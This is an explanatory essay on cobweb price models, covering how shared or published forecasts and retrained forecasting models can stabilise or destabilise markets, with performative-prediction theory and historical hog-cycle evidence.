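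A seller of perfect forecasts would have to know how many producers are naive this year, which no real forecaster does. But the instability does not require perfect forecasts. Hommes reports similar results when the better forecast is the equilibrium price and the cheaper one is adaptive. The instability depends on the stabilising forecast costing more, and on the producers who pay for it also calming the market for those who do not.

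### Lopsided beliefs

The set of forecasts agents can choose from also matters. In Brock and Hommes's market, naive producers expect no price change and nobody expects too large a change, so every error is an underestimate of the change. In *Beliefs asymmetry and price stability in a cobweb model*, Berardi (2021) added a third forecast that overestimates the change by as much as the naive forecast underestimates it. If the price is about to rise from 90 to 100, a naive producer expects 90 and a producer using the third forecast expects 110.

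Berardi sets the cost of both rules to zero. The rules' errors are equally large, so producers earn the same profits with either one, each rule attracts the same number of users, and the errors cancel. In a simulation that otherwise used Brock and Hommes's settings, the cycles vanished and the price went straight to equilibrium. When Berardi removed the naive rule and kept the overshooting one, the price approached equilibrium smoothly. Producers who overestimate a coming price rise breed extra pigs, which limits the rise.

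As Muth argued, agents' independent errors cancel out, and Berardi shows that even systematic errors do no harm if they are balanced around the correct forecast. If the errors are biased towards the last price, the market can become unstable, though price swings still fade when the bias is mild.

It is odd for the overshooting rule to be free, because a producer has to know the coming price change to expect twice that change, and anyone who knew it would simply forecast it correctly. A naive forecast needs only the previous price. Berardi bases a rule's cost on its accuracy and ignores how much information it requires. His result is therefore stronger as a warning to economists about how they choose a model's rules than as a reason to expect real markets to balance themselves.

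Berardi also mentions a contrasting 2010 result by Hommes and Florian Wagener. They found that a market can pass Guesnerie's test, so that perfect reasoners would reach equilibrium, and still fail to settle. This can happen when producers switch between an optimistic forecast, a pessimistic one and the equilibrium price, copying whichever has just been profitable.

### Why the answers conflict

Hommes and colleagues remarked in 2003 that theories of learning contradict one another about whether prices in a cobweb market settle. In a market where g = 3, farmers who average all past prices reach equilibrium. Farmers who can only reason about one another do not, and neither do farmers who switch quickly between forecasting methods and must pay for accurate forecasts. All three results are correct, but the farmers in each have different means of forecasting prices.

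Guesnerie's farmers know everything about the market except what the other farmers will do, and they can't deduce that when g is above 1. The averagers know neither curve, but the prices they have seen already reflect what everyone else did. A long record of prices can therefore replace knowledge of both the market and other people. It can't help in a new market or just after a change that makes old prices irrelevant, so Guesnerie's limit is the more relevant one in those cases.

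The cycles in Brock and Hommes's model depend on the free forecast using only the latest price. If the free forecast were the average of all past prices, the market would settle even if nobody paid for a better one. Producers can look up past prices for almost nothing, so the cost of an accurate forecast cannot by itself explain why they would keep going back to relying on the latest price alone.

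A better reason to rely on recent prices is that markets change. Farmers who suspect that demand has shifted will ignore older prices, which makes them quicker to follow a real change but also quicker to set off swings. Experiments can test how much of the past people actually use. In laboratory markets with a high g, people tend to get the average price about right, but the swings around it continue.

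## What changes when everyone follows the same forecast?

When all farmers act on the same published or purchased forecast, its errors do not average out across farmers, so prices become noisier. The forecast also sets how strongly the whole market reacts to last year's price, which can determine whether price swings fade or grow.

### Errors that no longer cancel

Suppose N farmers all try to forecast the equilibrium price, and each misses by a random amount with variance s². If the errors of any two farmers have correlation r, their average error has variance s²[r + (1 − r)/N]. (Averaging adds up N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r × s², then divides the total by N².) Each unit of error in the average forecast moves the price by g, so

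price variance = g²s²[r + (1 − r)/N].

Only the (1 − r)/N part shrinks as more farmers join. The table shows a market with 100 farmers, g = 1 and s = 10.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the price | Independent farmers who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 1 |

The 0.77 is Spiro's average for language models, which is probably too high for price forecasts. But even at 0.3, the top of the usual range for people, a hundred farmers would keep the price no steadier than three or four independent farmers would, and a million would do little better.

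The same thing happened with forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), 28 models contributed to the national forecast hub between April 2020 and November 2021. If their errors had been unbiased and uncorrelated, averaging them would have left less than a fifth of a single model's error. The actual gain was much smaller because the models tended to make similar errors. One cluster of 14 models had an average error correlation of 0.86. By the formula above, averaging those 14 removes only about 7% of the error.

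Combining language models' forecasts can help when their errors differ. Douven (2026, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*) asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money betting site. Douven fitted a weighted combination of the forecasts on older questions and tested it on questions settled after the models' training data ended. The weighted combination beat each individual model, the plain average and the median.

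In a pig market, a model's weight depends on how much its users produce rather than on anyone's choice, so a popular model counts heavily even if it makes the same errors as the others. Buyers who choose models for accuracy may also end up with little variety. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the strongest off-the-shelf models made tightly correlated predictions on questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. This is weaker evidence than correlated errors, since good forecasters also agree when they are right. Among the models Kim and colleagues compared, one from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

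A shared forecast can be attractive to each farmer and still make the market worse. Suppose the 100 farmers in the table make independent errors, and a company offers them a forecast with errors half as large. The first farmer to subscribe cuts the typical gap between their forecast and the actual price from about 10 to about 5. Once every farmer subscribes, a forecast that is 5 too high leads to a price 5 too low, so the gap is 10 again, and the standard deviation of the price has risen from 1 to 5. A farmer who then cancelled alone would do worse, because their gap would widen to about 11.

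The comparison changes if farmers' private errors were already correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the price already had a standard deviation of 5.5 before anyone subscribed, so the shared forecast makes the price slightly steadier.

The variance formula leaves out bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Spiro's three models all overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If every farm used a model that forecast the price 10 too high each year, the price in this market would average 10 below equilibrium until somebody corrected the model.

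### When the forecaster ignores the audience

A forecast with no random error can still destabilise a market. Suppose g is 1.5, so that naive farmers alone would produce growing swings. Farmers who produce a share φ of the output follow a public forecast, and the rest stay naive. The forecaster understands the cobweb and predicts that the next price deviation will be −g times the last one, which would be exactly right if no farmers followed the forecast.

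The average forecast deviation is now (1 − φ) − φg times the last price deviation. Multiplying by −g gives

new price deviation = [φg² − (1 − φ)g] × last price deviation.

The market settles if the multiplier in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so φ must lie between (g − 1)/[g(g + 1)] and 1/g. When g is 1.5, those limits are about 0.13 and 0.67.

When a moderate share of farmers follow the forecast, prices are steadier because these farmers cut back while the others, who expect the last price to continue, expand. After a price of 110, for example, the forecaster predicts 85. If 40% of farmers plan for 85 and the other 60% plan for 110, the average forecast is 100, and the actual price is also 100.

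If everyone follows the forecast, all the farmers plan for a price of 85, too few pigs reach the market and the price rises to 122.5. The forecaster then predicts about 66, and the next price is about 151. The price now climbs every year instead of alternating, while the forecaster keeps predicting a slump that the farmers prevent. Farms that keep a minimum herd would eventually stop the climb, but the price would stay high until the forecaster changed method.

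The range of adoption rates that steadies the market narrows as g rises. When g is 3, it runs only from 17% to 33%. When g is below 1, the market stays stable even if everyone follows the forecast, because the multiplier is then g², which is also below 1.

### When the forecaster allows for the audience

A more careful forecaster looks for a number that will come true after the audience has acted on it. If F is the forecast deviation, it has to satisfy

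F = −g[φF + (1 − φ) × last price deviation].

Solving for F gives a multiplier of −g(1 − φ)/(1 + gφ). This is the multiplier in Brock and Hommes's market, where the followers were producers who had paid for an accurate forecast. The table compares the two forecasters when g is 1.5.

| Share following the forecast | Multiplier, audience ignored | Multiplier, audience allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
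| 15% | −0.94 | −1.04 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.56 |
| 60% | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| 80% | 1.5 | −0.14 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 |

Wider adoption of the careful forecast always helps, and full adoption ends the swings at once.

With a small audience, however, the careless forecast steadies the market more than the careful one. When 40% of farmers use the forecast and the last price was 110, the careful forecaster correctly predicts 94.4, and prices keep alternating for a while. If the careless forecaster publishes 85 instead, the farmers who follow this exaggerated warning cut production enough to offset those who don't hear it. The price then goes straight to 100, although the forecast was 15 too low.

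Smyth (1973), in *Effect of Public Price Forecasts on Market Price Variation*, found a similar conflict in a cobweb model with random shocks and imperfect public forecasts. All the forecasts Smyth considered reduced the variance of the price, but those that reduced it most were not always the most accurate. A farm ministry that wanted the steadiest price might therefore have to publish forecasts it knew to be wrong, and farmers would eventually notice the errors.

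The careful forecaster also has to know how many producers will follow the forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) stresses that the forecaster needs every equation in the model, including how much producers will believe the forecast, and may never learn them all. In the market above, suppose every farm follows the forecast but the forecaster thinks that fewer than a third do. The price then moves further from equilibrium each year, as it did with the careless forecaster. A company whose forecasting software spreads quickly could make this mistake by relying on last year's customer numbers.

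Publishing the equilibrium price every year avoids the problem. The multiplier is then −g(1 − φ), so with g at 1.5 the market settles once more than a third of farmers follow the forecast, and no level of adoption makes the swings worse. But the forecaster has to know the equilibrium price. If every farmer followed a forecast stuck at 110, the price would stay at 85. Palacio-Vera reports that *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting* (Rothschild, 1964) found that a cobweb with an imperfect public forecast never reaches equilibrium, and persistent errors like this one may explain that result.

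Muth thought a public prediction would have no substantial effect unless it used inside information, because producers' expectations would already match it on average. In the illustration, the forecast matters only because many farmers would otherwise forecast naively. The effect a public forecast can have, good or bad, depends on how badly its readers would forecast without it.

### Can a published forecast come true?

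The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not succeed with theory and statistics alone. Any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so become wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe two replies from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered prices, and Herbert Simon considered elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all asked whether a forecaster can make a prediction that stays correct after people react to it.

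In the earlier pig market with g at 0.8, a forecast that everyone believes leads to a price of 180 − 0.8 × forecast. A forecast of 0 is too low, because the price would be 180, and a forecast of 180 is too high, because the price would be 36. The price changes smoothly as the forecast rises, so it must equal the forecast somewhere in between, in this case at 100.

Simon's version of the argument uses a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Every correct forecast lies on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Nobody can draw a line from the left edge to the right edge without touching that diagonal or lifting the pencil. The argument therefore works for a response of any shape, provided the outcome stays within limits and never jumps as the forecast changes. (With several outcomes at once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem,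 which extends the same idea to more dimensions.)

With negative feedback, the response line slopes downwards and crosses the diagonal only once, so only one forecast can come true. Positive feedback allows several such forecasts. In a bank run, for example, depositors withdraw their money if they expect others to withdraw theirs. A forecast of a run will come true if depositors believe it, and so will a forecast of calm, which gives a trusted forecaster some power to choose the outcome.

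The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone will find it. In more complicated settings, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy with uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Identical agents can also break the condition that the outcome must not jump as the forecast changes. Suppose every farm runs the same program, which raises a full herd if the forecast price is 100 or more and a small herd if it is lower. Full herds lead to a price of 80 and small herds to a price of 120, so no forecast can come true. If the farms' thresholds were spread out, output would rise gradually with the forecast, and with enough farms some forecast would be very nearly right.

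*Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) discusses the same difficulty for people deciding when to use a shared facility. Identical users who receive the same forecast all respond in the same way, so it is hard to spread them out. The paper nevertheless proves that, in its model, at least one forecasting policy produces forecasts of total use that come true.

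A forecaster can also handle a jump in the response by choosing between forecasts at random. With the identical farm programs, the forecaster could publish 100 in half the years and 99.9 in the other half. The forecasts and the prices would then both average about 100, so the record would pass a test for bias, even though every forecast would be off by about 20. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can learn random forecasts that pass such tests even when the response jumps, but also showed that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

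Perdomo's proof assumes that the information used to make each forecast does not depend on earlier forecasts. That assumption fails in a cobweb model with naive farmers, because last year's forecast helped set the price they now use to forecast this year's. It also fails when companies retrain forecasting models on prices those models helped set.

### What official outlooks have done

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) surveys farmers every March (78,858 of them in 2021) about what they intend to plant and publishes the totals. DTN's *Dissecting Prospective Plantings Report* (2021) explains that farmers are meant to get the figures early enough to change their plans if too many others intend to grow the same crop. If many farmers did so, the published totals would turn out to be wrong.

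Farmers as a group seem to stay close to their stated plans. farmdoc daily (2016) compared planting intentions with actual plantings over 20 years and found no significant average error. Cuts in some years could have offset expansions in others, but the largest error for corn was below 3.5%, which suggests that any net reaction to the published intentions was small. Cotton was less predictable, and in 2007 the intentions overestimated its acreage by 12%.

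Many farmers have already decided what to plant by the time the figures appear. AgWeb's *68% Of Farmers Say They've Locked In Their 2021 Crop Mix* describes a poll of 772 farmers in late March. Of these, 522 said they would keep their plans whatever the USDA reported, so at most a third were open to changing them.

Traders react more visibly than farmers. In a separate farmdoc daily analysis of 34 years of soybean planting reports, the volatility of November soybean futures (contracts that fix a price for later delivery) was about 145% higher on the days the reports came out. Prices fell by an average of 1.72% when farmers intended to plant more than traders had expected, and rose by an average of 0.71% when they intended to plant less. Both moves discourage farmers from growing too much of the same crop.

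USDA's forecasts were more accurate than private ones in 22 of 34 years, so traders had good reason to follow them. But a price change on the day of a report does not show whether planting reports reduce swings from one year to the next.

More accurate forecasts may still be worth having, though not for everyone. In the model from *Welfare Implications of More Accurate Rational Forecast Prices* (1976), producers and consumers both gain from better estimates of changes in demand. With better estimates of changes in supply, producers gain more than consumers lose.

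In September 1927, USDA predicted that cotton prices would fall over the next few months, and they did. Congress thought the forecast had caused the fall and banned USDA from publishing any more cotton price forecasts, as Townsend recounts in *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals*.

Congress could have been right that the forecast lowered the price. It came out in September, too late for farmers to plant less cotton, but anyone holding cotton could sell it before the expected fall and so push the price down. This is positive feedback, as in a share market. Had the same forecast come out before planting, farmers might have planted less and kept the price up. USDA may also simply have predicted correctly, and a single episode cannot settle the question. The ban on such forecasts took effect in 1929, and Congress did not lift it until 2008 (Isengildina-Massa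 and MacDonald, 2009, *U.S. Cotton Prices and the World Cotton Market*).

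## What happens when forecasting models retrain on the outcomes they cause?

The forecasters in the previous section kept to one method year after year. A company that sells forecasting software is more likely to refit its model whenever new prices arrive, and by then its customers' decisions have helped to set those prices. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this loop into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if deploying it changes the data on which the model will next be judged and retrained. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because an app that reports a quiet road sends drivers to it.

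Engineers usually retrain a model when its data change. If the model itself is causing the change, retraining may catch up with the change or prolong it.

### Stable models and best models

A model is performatively stable if it fits the data that result from its own deployment better than any other model would, so retraining on those data produces the same model. A stable model can differ from a performatively optimal one, which has the smallest error when each model is tested on the data its own deployment would produce.

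Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. A forecast of 0.75 is stable because it makes the chance 0.75. But a forecast of about 0.83 has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the chance of heads is then only about 0.77. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

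*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the largest error of any available model after deployment, and ordinary retraining leads directly to it. In the cobweb, by contrast, the equilibrium price is both the stable forecast and the best one, as long as the random part of the price does not depend on the forecast.

### The condition for retraining to settle

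Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity** is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is the average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness** is the most that the slope of the loss (the measure of error) can change when the data shift by one unit.
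- **Strong convexity** is the least that the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness.

To see why, suppose two versions of a model are one unit apart. Their data differ by at most the sensitivity, which changes the slope of the loss by at most sensitivity × smoothness. Retraining moves each version to the new low point, and this move is shorter when the loss curves more sharply. The retrained versions are therefore at most sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity apart. If that number is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model, and seven rounds remove more than 99% of it.

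None of the three assumptions can be dropped. If the loss is linear, for example, it has no curvature to limit how far the model moves, and retraining can make the model jump between the two ends of the permitted range forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

### The cobweb as a retraining problem

In the simplest cobweb, the forecasting model has a single parameter, the forecast's deviation from equilibrium. Raising it by one unit lowers every price by g, so the sensitivity is g. If the loss is half the squared error, its smoothness and strong convexity constants are both 1, and the condition for convergence becomes g < 1.

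This is the old limit for naive farmers, and the dynamics are the same too. The single number that best fits a set of prices is their average, and the prices under the current forecast average −g times its deviation. Full retraining on the latest data therefore gives

new forecast deviation = −g × old forecast deviation.

A company that refits its model perfectly to the newest prices is following the pig farmer's rule. Collecting more prices under each version of the model removes noise from the average but leaves the multiplier at −g.

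Many systems adjust the old model slightly instead of refitting it from scratch. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the loss. Here the slope of the loss is the forecast minus the price, which averages (1 + g) times the forecast deviation. With a step size of η, the result is

new forecast deviation = [1 − η(1 + g)] × old forecast deviation.

These are adaptive expectations, with η as the updating weight. The market therefore settles whenever η meets Nerlove's condition, even at values of g for which full retraining produces growing swings.

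The general theorem needs a stricter condition because sensitivity measures the size of the response but not its direction. If prices rose by g when the forecast rose by one unit, the multiplier for gradient steps would be 1 + η(g − 1). With g above 1, that exceeds 1 for every step size, so smaller steps would slow the divergence but not stop it. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for gradient steps is stricter still, and would cover a cobweb only if g were below one half. A model that learns slowly may still settle in a cobweb that fails these tests.

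### Many models predicting one outcome

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several agents who predict the same outcome and all influence it. A higher forecast from an agent lowers the outcome in proportion to that agent's influence parameter. The sum of these parameters, the total influence, corresponds to g.

A version with single-number forecasts shows how each agent's caution can fail to protect the group. If every agent takes gradient steps of size 0.1, has an influence of 0.5, and starts with the same forecast, that forecast's deviation is multiplied each round by 1 − 0.1 × (1 + total influence).

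| Agents | Total influence | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | Settles slowly |
| 18 | 9 | 0 | Settles in one round |
| 37 | 18.5 | −0.95 | Swings that fade |
| 38 | 19 | −1 | A lasting two-cycle |
| 40 | 20 | −1.1 | Swings that grow |

Each agent corrects only a tenth of its error, but 38 of them do so at once and in the same direction. (The table uses half the squared error as the loss. Piliouras and Yu use the full squared error, which doubles every step, so the limit would be 18 agents.)

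Even if the agents start with different forecasts, the forecasts converge because all the agents learn from the same outcome. The differences shrink by a tenth each round, whatever the outcome is, so 12% of the original disagreement is left after 20 rounds. With 40 agents, the forecasts grow more alike while their average swings more widely.

Piliouras and Yu's own agents forecast with a weighted mix of observable features, such as feed costs and herd sizes. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The agents update them with a method called exponentiated gradient. An agent multiplies each weight by a factor, which is larger the more that increasing the weight would have reduced the latest error, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

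Piliouras and Yu first show that, for any given set of influences and under some technical conditions, sufficiently small learning rates bring the agents to the stable point, which in this model is also the best one. They then show that if the agents share a fixed learning rate and use two features, the system becomes chaotic once total influence exceeds a limit they call the "carrying capacity". Lowering the learning rate raises this limit but never removes it.

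This is Li-Yorke chaos, named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. It involves an uncountable set of starting points, and the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart. Cycles of every length also exist. This alone does not mean that a typical path is erratic, because these starting points may be so rare that a random start would miss them.

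Piliouras and Yu therefore also ran simulations. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a total influence of 14, the weight on one feature in their equation starts at 0.20, then moves to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34. The stable value is 0.70. At that learning rate, the stable point stops attracting nearby paths once total influence exceeds about 8.5. The motion remained irregular when agents had to estimate the slope of their loss from small samples.

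To prove chaos, Piliouras and Yu assume that all agents start with identical weights. Because the agents also share a learning rate and data, their weights stay identical, and one equation describes the whole group. The theorem therefore applies most directly to copies of one model. A single very influential agent would behave the same way as these copies.

### Does each new agent add influence?

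The limit of 38 agents exists only because each new agent adds 0.5 of influence without reducing the others' influence. If a fixed total influence of 3 is instead divided among the agents, the multiplier is 0.6 whether there are 38 agents or 38,000.

New farms can increase the influence of forecasts in the pig market. Suppose the earlier market, with g at 0.8, consists of 100 equal farms. Another 25 such farms would raise the slope of supply by a quarter and bring g to 1, which is enough to stop full retraining from settling, though the equilibrium price would fall only from 100 to 87.5. Retraining in steps of 0.1 would settle as long as g stayed below 19, a limit the market would reach at 2,375 farms. But at 1,000 farms, the pigs raised regardless of price would already meet all demand at a price of zero, so farms would stop entering long before that. If the number of buyers grew along with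 the number of farms, g would not rise.

Forecasting software mostly spreads among producers who are already in the market. A farm that switches to it replaces one forecast with another and adds no influence unless it also responds more strongly than before. For example, if the software acts on every forecast and the farmer used to ignore half of them, g could double without any new farms. The strength of each response may therefore be a better warning sign than the number of agents.

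Piliouras and Yu interpret the influence parameters as the capital of each hedge fund. Their equation has negative feedback, but a fund that buys whatever it expects to rise creates positive feedback by pushing the price towards its own forecast. The equation fits better if funds are predicting how much profit a trading signal still offers, since trading on the signal tends to use up that profit. When a fund wins clients from a rival, capital moves between the two funds without changing the total.

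### Who influences whom

Several companies' models can affect one another even if they don't all share one price. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of competing map apps, whose recommendations together determine the travel times they are all trying to forecast. The paper proves that retraining converges if the players' combined sensitivity is small enough. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) estimates the sensitivities during retraining and adjusts the players' losses until this condition holds. Such adjustments can change where retraining converges, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) warns that they may eliminate the equilibria that matter.

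A single combined number can hide how influence passes between agents. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) instead uses a matrix of every agent's influence on every other. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied each round in the long run, is below 1.

If ten agents that each fully retrain and have an influence of 0.5 are arranged in a ring, with each affecting only the next, a disturbance halves at every step and dies out. The condition used by Narang and colleagues cannot confirm this, because it combines the ten influences into 1.58. If all ten agents instead act in one market, so that each affects every agent including itself, the spectral radius is 5. Agents with the same individual influence are therefore far less stable when they share a price than when they form a ring.

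Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a noisy system beyond the threshold in which every learning method incurs losses that keep accumulating for some time. Their system has positive feedback, and they do not claim that every system beyond the threshold is impossible to learn. A cobweb model with g = 3 is well beyond the threshold, yet agents who take small steps still settle.

Finding a stable model can also be computationally hard. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, just above the threshold of Perdomo and colleagues, the problem is as hard in the worst case as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game. No known method finds one efficiently in large games. The result holds even for squared loss and straight-line responses, but it concerns models with many parameters. When there is only one price and one forecast, a few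 lines of algebra are enough to find a stable model.

### Learning from the whole record

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a stability result without any conditions on how the data respond. It uses a learner's regret, which is its total error minus that of the single model that would have done best in hindsight. If regret per round shrinks towards zero, choosing at random among all the models deployed so far is stable on average, meaning that no single model would have done better on the resulting data. The result also holds for several learners at once. It is consistent with the chaos in Piliouras and Yu's work, because their agents take steps of constant size, and low regret in such settings requires steps that get smaller over time.

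This kind of stability does not always stop outcomes from oscillating. In an example that goes back to Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. If a model retrains only on the latest outcome, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely. If it retrains on the whole record, its forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and approach one half. The outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0, so each forecast is eventually wrong by about one half.

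In the linear cobweb model, by contrast, vanishing regret means that forecasts and prices both end up close to equilibrium nearly all the time. If the squared deviation of forecasts from equilibrium averages q, the learner's squared error averages (1 + g)²q plus noise, while the best fixed forecast would have had at most g²q plus noise. The regret per round is therefore at least (1 + 2g)q, so q must vanish when regret does. This generalises the earlier result for farmers who average all past prices.

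Each trial of a new model also takes time. Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large online platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day and still release only a few dozen models a year. Their method needs far fewer releases to reach a highly accurate result, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with thirty parameters would still take decades to stabilise in pig farming, where each outcome takes most of a year.

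### Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers have mostly tested these theories on simulated responses. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records, but they used a formula to simulate how borrowers would react to the bank's model. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) found the same reliance on simulation across the field and called for more studies of real cases.

There is better evidence that deployed predictions change behaviour. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on a study of search advertising in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised clicks from about 2.3 to 2.8 per hundred views, an increase of 21%. Placing an advertisement first because a model predicts it will be popular can therefore make it more popular. Estimating a sensitivity from this result would also require knowing how much a retrained model reorders the advertisements.

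Real responses may also jump when the model changes slightly, which the original convergence theorem assumes does not happen. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, where students receive extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Graduation rates were higher just below the cutoff than just above it. A small change in the model can therefore move a student across the cutoff and abruptly change their chance of graduating.

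Nobody seems to have measured the influences in a group of deployed models and checked whether they predict which groups become unstable. Mahrous and Di Pietro leave this to future work, explaining that it is difficult because one would have to know how a company's model would have changed if a rival had deployed a different one. When both companies change their models in the same month, the cause may be one company's forecasts or a rise in feed costs that affected both.

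## Do real commodity cycles come from forecasting errors?

Economists have much longer records of farm prices than of deployed forecasting models. Hog prices and cattle numbers have risen and fallen for more than a century, and grain prices have jumped and collapsed. Forecasting errors cause some of these swings, though probably less than the pig farmer's story suggests.

### The hog cycle

Zawadzka credits the name "pig cycle" to Samuel Benner, who published a book of price forecasts in 1895. *Hog Cycles and Countercyclical Production Response* (Hayes and Schmitz, 1985) quotes Benner's view that the rise and fall of hog prices was "as alternatively certain as the diurnal revolutions of the earth upon its axis". Farmers who believed this could expand their herds for two years, cut them for the next two, and repeat.

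The four-year rhythm lasted, but it was less exact than Benner promised. eXtension's *Understanding Hog Production and Price Cycles* lists eight or nine complete cycles in US production between 1950 and 1987, depending on whether 1975 to 1982 counts as one cycle or two. The average cycle therefore lasted 4.1 to 4.6 years, but cycles varied in length and size. Holt and Craig studied monthly data from 1910 to 2004 in *Nonlinear Dynamics and Structural Change in the U.S. Hog—Corn Cycle* (2006) and found that the cycle had changed over time.

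According to The Pig Site's *CME* (2013), US slaughter numbers kept to the pattern until 2002, except in the early 1970s, after Russian grain purchases had raised feed prices, and in 1994. After 2002 the production cycle faded, but producers' profits rose and fell as much as ever. Profits also depend on demand, which has varied. Tonsor's (2026) index of US retail demand for pork starts at 100 in early 2000, has since ranged from 73 to 123, and stood at 93 in early 2026. Disease adds to the uncertainty. The economist Altin Kalo told Pork Business, for *Knowns, Unknowns and the Bottom Line*, that analysts learn how many pigs disease has killed only when they compare slaughter numbers with the breeding stock.

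China's pork market went through four cycles of three to four years each between 1996 and 2009, according to studies cited in The Pig Site's *Cycles in China's Pork Market*. After prices jumped in 2007, the government intervened heavily to steady them. In 2018, African swine fever reached China and destroyed much of the herd. Pork prices soared in 2019, farms rebuilt quickly, and by 2021 there was a glut. Disease started that swing, but farmers in a cobweb model would also rebuild too far.

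### Why four years instead of two?

Pregnancy and fattening take about ten months in hogs, so a cycle in the basic cobweb model should last twice that, or under two years. The real cycle is about twice as long as this, which critics have cited as evidence against the model.

Ten months may be the wrong delay, because a farmer who expands by keeping young sows has to raise them to breeding age first. According to The Pig Site, raising the sows, breeding them and fattening their offspring takes 18 to 20 months in China. Doubling that gives a cycle of 36 to 40 months, close to the one observed. But farmers can also respond faster by keeping older sows for another litter.

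In papers from 1935 to 1940, Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler found that the way British pig farming was organised added a further delay. Ruth, Cloutier and Garcia (1998) summarise their evidence in *A Nonlinear Model of Information and Coordination in Hog Production*. The British cycle lasted 41 months on average. Breeders sold young pigs to separate businesses, called feeders, which fattened them for about five months. When bacon prices rose, feeders' profits improved first, and feeders then bid up the price of young pigs. Breeders' profits changed direction about nine months after feeders' profits did. Breeding and fattening took another twelve months, so the pig population changed direction 21 months after the ratio of feed prices to bacon prices did.

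According to Poitras, Coase and Fowler rejected the idea that producers simply expect current prices and costs to continue. They found that breeders responded at once to changes in their own profits. But changes in bacon prices reached breeders late, because they did so only through the market for young pigs. Feeders still made forecasting errors, since they could not tell when bacon prices would peak and kept paying more for young pigs in the meantime. The British evidence therefore counts against naive expectations without ruling out other forecasting errors.

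Ruth and colleagues simulated this account. The cycle lasted 22 months when producers expected current prices to continue and reacted at once, and 41 months when breeders and feeders reacted more slowly. Ruth and colleagues took the delays from Coase and Fowler's description of the same market, so the match shows that the account is consistent but does not test it independently. The 21-month lag is also weak evidence. Pork is cheapest when pigs are most plentiful, so in any 41-month cycle pig numbers peak roughly half a cycle after prices do, whatever the cause.

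Larson (1964), in *The Hog Cycle as Harmonic Motion*, obtained a four-year cycle by assuming that farmers respond to the price by choosing how fast to change production, rather than how much to produce as in the cobweb model. They therefore keep expanding for as long as the price is above normal, and planned production peaks when the price falls back to normal. The pigs planned at that peak reach the market one production delay later, when the price is lowest. The price takes a quarter of a cycle to fall from normal to its lowest point, so a full cycle takes four delays, or about four years.

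To put this in symbols, let q be the deviation of planned output from normal, T the delay, and k the strength of the response. Larson's rule becomes

rate of change of q now = −k × (q one delay ago).

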